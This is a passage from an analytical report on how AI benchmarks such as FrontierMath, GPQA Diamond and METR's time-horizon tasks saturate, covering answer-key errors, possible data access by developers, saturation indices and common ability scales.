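LabIndex cites an Epoch estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. A perfect model that guessed on those would score about 94%, and GPT-6 Astra has already scored higher. Either the estimate is too high or models have become good at predicting the official answer even when it is doubtful.

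Scores for the same model can differ between testers by as much as months of progress. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in test settings. The gap was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google reported 86.4% and Epoch AI measured 84.8%.

### How mathematicians built FrontierMath

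Epoch released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, *FrontierMath*, 2024). One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. The answers are large numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for errors and ambiguity and assessed its difficulty.

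Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, consists of research-level problems.

Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and let them write and run code. None solved more than 2% of the problems. Fields Medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems. He expected that in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take something like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI and algebra software.

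Besiroglu and colleagues used the simplest form of difficulty selection. They chose the level of difficulty with models in mind, because the best models already scored above 90% on older mathematics tests. They do not describe removing problems that a model had solved.

Tier 4 is the partial exception. Scientific American reports that mathematicians were offered $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, could not solve. Epoch AI had invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day retreat to finish the tier and asked each to bring a problem that tested models on a technique from their own research. The payment gave writers a reason to replace problems that o4-mini solved or make them harder, even without a rule excluding those problems.

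Problems that are hard for people are not always equally hard for models. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, eight teams totaling about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts worked on 23 problems for four and a half hours with internet access. The teams' combined score was higher than o4-mini's, but o4-mini beat the average team, likely in part because a model has some knowledge of every branch of mathematics, while a team of four or five people has gaps.

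### FrontierMath's rise from under 2% to 94%

OpenAI announced o3 about six weeks after FrontierMath came out, and the best score jumped to 24%. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored only about 10% in Epoch AI's own test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, also from Epoch AI, lists possible reasons for the difference, including the software around the model, the amount of computing power, and the number of problems, which was 180 in one test and 290 in the other.

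The best score reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, compared with a median forecast of 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4 in the first half of 2026.

By September 2026 the top score on FrontierMath was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd does not say which tiers this covers, but it is probably Tiers 1 to 3. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is consistent with solving 40 of Epoch's 41 private problems in that tier.

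The last part of this rise needs a correction because the benchmark changed in June 2026. When FrontierMath came out, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a new version in which Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

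If a third of the problems had been impossible to get credit for, the highest possible score on the old version would have been about 67%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would then correspond to about 75% on the remaining problems. Of the 44 points between that 50% and the 94% in September, about 25 would come from fixing the benchmark and 19 from better models. These figures are rough because models may have earned credit on some of the faulty problems.

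An earlier estimate of FrontierMath's difficulty may need the same correction. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an October 2025 analysis in which Burnham concluded that less than 70% of the problems were within reach of models at the time, and that models had solved 57% at least once. Many of the roughly 30% that seemed too hard may have had wrong answers.

Keeping only the questions that models get wrong can raise the share with wrong answer keys, as it probably did on Humanity's Last Exam. But FrontierMath's first three tiers had no such filter. Very hard questions evidently have many wrong answer keys even without one, because few people can check the answers.

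Forecasters also misread the early scores. In August 2025 Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% by 2030. He attributes his error partly to not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Under the Rasch model, the two rises are nearly equal, because each roughly doubles the odds of success. The HellaSwag forecast contained a similar mistake.

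### Starting score and time to saturation

The table shows the best scores at similar dates. They come from different testers, and the last row uses the corrected version of FrontierMath.

| Date | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 39% | | |
| Autumn 2024 | 77% | under 2% | |
| December 2024 | 88% | 24% | |
| December 2025 | 92.9% | 40.7% | |
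| First half of 2026 | about 94% | 50% | 38% |
| September 2026 | 96.0% | 94% (probably these tiers) | 97.6% |

If saturation means a score of 90%, GPQA Diamond took about 25 months to saturate and FrontierMath took at most 22. With the 80% rule, GPQA Diamond took 13 months and FrontierMath took between 14 and 22. The times look similar at 90% but may be quite different at 80%. By Akhtar and colleagues' definition, Tier 4 was arguably not saturated even in September, because the other four models OpenAI lists scored well below the top model, between 73.2% and 87.8%.

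The starting scores differed far more. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA, or about 19% after correcting for lucky guesses. The first models tested on FrontierMath solved under 2% of the problems, so their odds of success were at least 11 times lower. At the worked example's pace, making up that difference would take more than a year. Scores on FrontierMath nevertheless reached 90% at least as quickly as scores on GPQA.

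A first score near zero therefore mostly shows how hard the builders made the benchmark relative to the models of the day. It does not show that the benchmark will last or that the builders filtered out questions models could solve. OpenAI reported 73% on GPQA Diamond for o1-preview two months before the same model scored under 2% on FrontierMath.

The comparison also shows that filtering can't explain every large gain. FrontierMath scores rose by more than 90 points, although its first three tiers had no model filter and the gain included no rebound from a recorded zero. Corrections to the answer keys account for some of the gain, but most of it must come from newer models solving problems that earlier ones could not.

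Two cases still cannot establish how starting score relates to speed. GPQA spent its first ten months in the period before reasoning models, while FrontierMath came out just as they were becoming widespread. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, and models may have improved faster at mathematics because a program can check their answers, which makes the subject well suited to training by trial and error. Both benchmarks are famous, partly because they stayed useful for a while, so they are not a random sample. A third case could easily change the pattern. Humanity's Last Exam came out two months after FrontierMath with a higher first score, and no model had reached 80% on it by November 2026.

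### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath gives an unusually direct reason to suspect a release effect, because OpenAI, which competes on the benchmark, owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see nearly all the solutions. Epoch AI made this public only after OpenAI announced o3's score. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

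Epoch withholds some solutions from OpenAI to check whether access inflates the company's scores. OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version, but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, and neither for the other 20.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
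|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch reports that neither is statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of leaked answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

The samples are small, however. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1 to 3 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so these results could not rule out a substantial advantage. The comparison can also detect only leaked answers. If OpenAI used the problems to decide which training methods worked best for advanced mathematics, its models would do better on the withheld problems too, and the two columns would look the same.

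Results from rival companies are more informative. On the corrected Tier 4, OpenAI lists 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 83.0% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of only two problems. Anthropic had no access to the private problems, so access was not necessary for a high score, although it may have helped OpenAI reach one sooner.

Leaked answers also cannot explain new mathematics. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Models had clearly become much better at mathematics in general, but these results do not show whether they would have improved as quickly without FrontierMath.

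Developers had a reason to aim for high scores. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra mentions the model's FrontierMath result in the opening paragraph and includes GPQA Diamond in its table of academic results. A company that advertises a score benefits from raising it, whether by improving its models in general or by training on similar questions.

The timing of o3 is harder to interpret. Six weeks is too short for the public announcement of FrontierMath to have shaped a new model, but OpenAI commissioned the problems and may have received some earlier. OpenAI may also have paid for FrontierMath because mathematics was already a priority. On a scale that Epoch uses to combine many benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but not in software engineering, which would be expected either if FrontierMath had helped OpenAI or if OpenAI had already prioritized mathematics.

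### When experts can no longer set the bar

GPQA and FrontierMath both depended on finding questions that experts could answer and models could not. In the May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, Burnham argues that this approach no longer works for the usual reasoning tests, which use only text, have answers that are easy to grade, and set tasks that experts can do within several hours. Burnham uses GPQA as the main example and advises benchmark builders to give up at least one of these features.

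Benchmark builders can include images. Burnham's team laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Builders can also set longer tasks or accept work that needs human judges, as when the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions. They can also set problems that no person has solved.

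Humanity's Last Exam is a partial counterexample. Most of its questions fit the old description, and the best models still get many of them wrong, though faulty answer keys account for some of those errors.

If Burnham is right, it has become much harder for builders to write tests just beyond current models' abilities. Tests like GPQA relied on a gap between models and experts, much like HellaSwag's "Goldilocks" zone, and that gap has nearly closed for short written questions. Builders can still get a low first score by switching to a format in which models are weaker, but the score will partly reflect that choice.

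New formats may also saturate quickly. Tom Adamczewski, also at Epoch, designed MirrorCode as a very hard programming benchmark in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Models saturated many of its early tasks before Epoch released it. On one test of keeping track of very long texts, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored less than 40%.

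Unsolved problems leave more room for scores to rise. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of them called Open Problems. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and serious attempts to solve them had failed. A program can check a proposed solution even though nobody knows one in advance. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch tested it.

In September 2026 Epoch added a set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open that August. AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget (Burnham, 2026, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*). Choosing open problems again selects partly for model failure. A quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, so some models, as well as people, had probably tried and failed to solve any well-known problem that was still open. Some of those failures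 may have been due to bad luck or a small budget, so the first scores could include a small rebound.

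## What comparisons across many benchmarks show

The benchmarks examined so far are famous, so they may not be typical. Studies of many benchmarks can show how common saturation is and which benchmark features are correlated with it. They can also estimate how fast models improve in general, as a baseline for judging progress on a single benchmark.

### Saturation in 60 language benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues collected 60 text-only benchmarks, mostly from the reports that AI companies publish with new models. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

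R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the standard error. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is 1.0 point and the standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

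Akhtar and colleagues get a standard error of 3.4 points for MATH-500, where the ordinary formula gives 0.7, because they replace the number of items with its square root. This treats the benchmark's 500 problems as if there were about 22. They argue that the largest benchmarks would otherwise look unsaturated because of their size. The last column of the table recalculates their examples with the ordinary standard error.

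| Benchmark | Items | Gap | Published index | Index with ordinary standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

Under the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stay in the same order, but only 18% of the 60 stay in the same one of the study's five levels. The main finding, that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated, therefore depends heavily on this setting.

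The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index value in the table although its top models score only about 79%, a result that Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. Models may be stuck on some of the 29 benchmarks rather than have solved them.

### Age, size, secrecy and popularity

When Akhtar and colleagues analysed the recorded features together, a benchmark's age and its number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size comes partly from how the index is calculated. More items shrink the standard error, which raises R and lowers the index even if no score changes. If MATH-500 had 10,000 problems and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.92 to 0.68.

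The effect of age is modest. About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend is not statistically significant by itself. The sample may understate the effect because old benchmarks that saturated early are probably missing. Benchmarks taken from company reports had to appear in at least five reports between 2022 and 2025, and companies tend to drop tests that their models have solved.

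Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping test questions private protects a benchmark from saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks studied were private. Even if none of those four had been highly saturated, chance could have explained the result, because four benchmarks picked at random from the collection would include no highly saturated ones about 6% of the time. The study could hardly have detected a benefit, so its advice not to rely on private test sets needs other support.

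Popularity is more directly relevant to the release effect. If attention to a benchmark speeds up progress on it, the most widely used benchmarks should saturate sooner. Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but they were also older. After controlling for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22, which is not significant. The correlation between saturation and appearances in company reports was only 0.05.

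This is only weak evidence against a large effect of popularity, because with so few benchmarks a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Nearly all the benchmarks were also well known. A better test would include obscure ones that developers had never tried to improve on.

### Why the study cannot isolate difficulty selection

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks are more saturated because developers keep tuning models against the same questions until the leading scores converge. They acknowledge that their analysis does not identify the cause. Models have also had more time to improve since an older benchmark was released. In the worked example, the best score rose past 90% within three years even though nobody tuned models to the benchmark.

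Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how far each benchmark was beyond the models available when it was released. According to the study's appendix, its 23 annotators recorded the best score in the paper that introduced each benchmark. For MATH-500, that was 6.9%, by GPT-2. But the study does not name this score among the predictors for its joint analysis.

The appendix records whether experts, crowdworkers or language models produced the items, but it has no field for whether builders had filtered them against a model. A benchmark containing only questions a model got wrong could therefore have the same entry as one that kept every question.

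Suppose two three-year-old benchmarks started at 5% and 60%, and only the second is saturated. Developers may have tuned their models to it more, or its scores may have had less far to rise. The study's predictors cannot distinguish these possibilities. The index also doesn't measure speed, because it describes how close the leading models are at one moment, not how long they took to get there.

### Adversarial design and longer lifetimes

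Akhtar and colleagues suggest that adversarial design, meaning writing or choosing items to defeat models, may help a benchmark resist saturation. This seems to contradict the idea that difficulty selection produces fast saturation.

A benchmark's scores can rise steeply even if it takes a long time to saturate. In the worked example, filtering made the rise steeper but slightly delayed saturation. Adversarial NLI took years longer to saturate than SWAG, despite its recorded score of zero.

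The evidence for this suggestion is thin. Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-made benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. They name BIG-Bench Hard as one that remains unsaturated, but models had already passed its human threshold in the paper that introduced it. HellaSwag had a strong filter, and a model reached 80% on it within two months.

They also recommend updating benchmarks regularly and cite Dynabench as an example. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench are also updated, but both have high indices. When updates do help, it may be because they repeat the difficulty selection, as new rounds of Adversarial NLI did.

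### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Looking for a release effect requires a measure of progress that does not depend on one benchmark's difficulty. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind built one in December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a formula much like the item response model but applied to whole benchmarks:

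score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope is high when a benchmark's items are similar in difficulty.

Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place those benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a harder one have a slope of 1. A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark has an ability of 1. If it scores 27% on the hard one, the hard one's difficulty must be 2. A newer model tested only on the hard benchmark that scores 73% has an ability of 3, and should score about 95% on the easy one.

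A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so the researchers fixed them by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best available models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A year's progress was therefore about equal to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

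Such a scale can remove the bend that difficulty selection creates in a score curve. In the worked example, the score on the kept items rose almost twice as much in the year after release as in the year before. In Epoch's formula, the logarithm of the odds of success rises linearly with ability. Measured that way, the gains are 1.4 in the year before release and 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7 in the three years after. The sudden acceleration disappears, and ability rises past the benchmark's difficulty at a fairly steady pace.

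Epoch AI gives a related reason for combining benchmarks. It says that a single test can compare models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and that models now pass through the middle quickly.

### Signs of acceleration

When the researchers looked for a single change in the pace of progress on the common scale, the best fit was in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. That is a 1.95-fold acceleration, just below the twofold threshold they had chosen for counting one as detected. In simulations with no acceleration, their method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average.

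They attribute the faster progress of the following year mainly to reasoning models, though the estimated break came several months before o1. There are so few leading models on either side of the break that its estimated date could easily be off by that much. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam both appeared later, so their release cannot explain a break in April 2024. GPQA appeared five months before the break, so its release could have contributed, but the timing is little evidence that it did.

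METR estimated a more recent 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If AI is speeding up research, faster progress after a benchmark's release is even weaker evidence that the benchmark helped.

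### What a single ability score can hide

A common scale is much better at correcting for difficulty than at finding a release effect. If a new benchmark leads developers to improve one narrow skill, the models' overall ability scores will barely move, because that benchmark is only one of 38. The models should instead score higher on that benchmark than their general ability predicts.

But the program estimates the benchmark's difficulty and slope from those same scores. If the scores rise unusually fast, the program can fit a higher slope, and the result looks the same whether the cause is a release effect or a narrow range of item difficulty. Scores from many models built before the release would help, because they could be used to estimate the slope before any release effect could begin.

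Models differ in ways that a single number doesn't capture. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different skills. If they do, they could be responding to customers just as easily as to benchmarks.

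The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. The 38 probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding any information. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so nearly all the scores on them lie on the flat early part of the curve, and the researchers think the program overestimates their difficulty. The HellaSwag forecast went wrong for a similar reason.

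Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do, so Epoch's 1.95-fold speed-up is a speed-up only in Epoch's units.

### METR's task-length measure

METR instead measured the difficulty of tasks by how long people need to complete them, partly to avoid the problem of difficulty selection. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) complain that benchmarks are "often adversarially selected for tasks that current models struggle with", and give HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. They worried that such selection makes comparisons between models and people unfair. It distorts comparisons over time for the same reason.

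They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours. The shortest include picking out a type of file by its name, and one of the longer ones is to make a financial program run 30 times faster. Professionals attempted most of the tasks, and Kwa and colleagues estimated the times for the rest. They then fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log horizon − log task time)))

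The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is again close to an item response model, except that difficulty is measured by how long tasks take people, not by the models' own results. A task's difficulty rating therefore doesn't rise when the latest model fails it.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, with signs of faster growth from 2024. Scores on a benchmark of only one-hour tasks would have stayed near zero for most of that period and then risen suddenly.

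Measured progress still depends on which tasks are chosen. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 very short tasks so that they could measure models from before 2023, and METR has had to add long ones as models improved. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The measured improvement from that version of GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore rose from 16-fold to 59-fold, mainly because of different tasks and random variation between runs. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

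The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for models hardly increases as human time rises from 2 minutes to 30. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

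By METR's revised figures, the best models crossed most of that easy stretch between 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of 60 minutes. Some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may therefore have the same cause as a steep rise in scores on a benchmark whose items are all about equally hard. That cause can't explain all of it, because horizons kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes and Epoch's scale, which does not use human completion times, shows a similar acceleration.

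The doubling time holds up well against errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more capable people, which could affect the trend itself.

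A wide range of difficulty delays saturation but does not prevent it, and METR's set of tasks was nearly saturated by early 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

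METR's latest update, published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

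Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Even there, the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year.

This contrast could mean that models improve fastest on whatever benchmarks measure, since most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can check. It could also arise because developers can train models on checkable tasks of their own. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing benchmarked skills with equally checkable skills that have no public benchmark.
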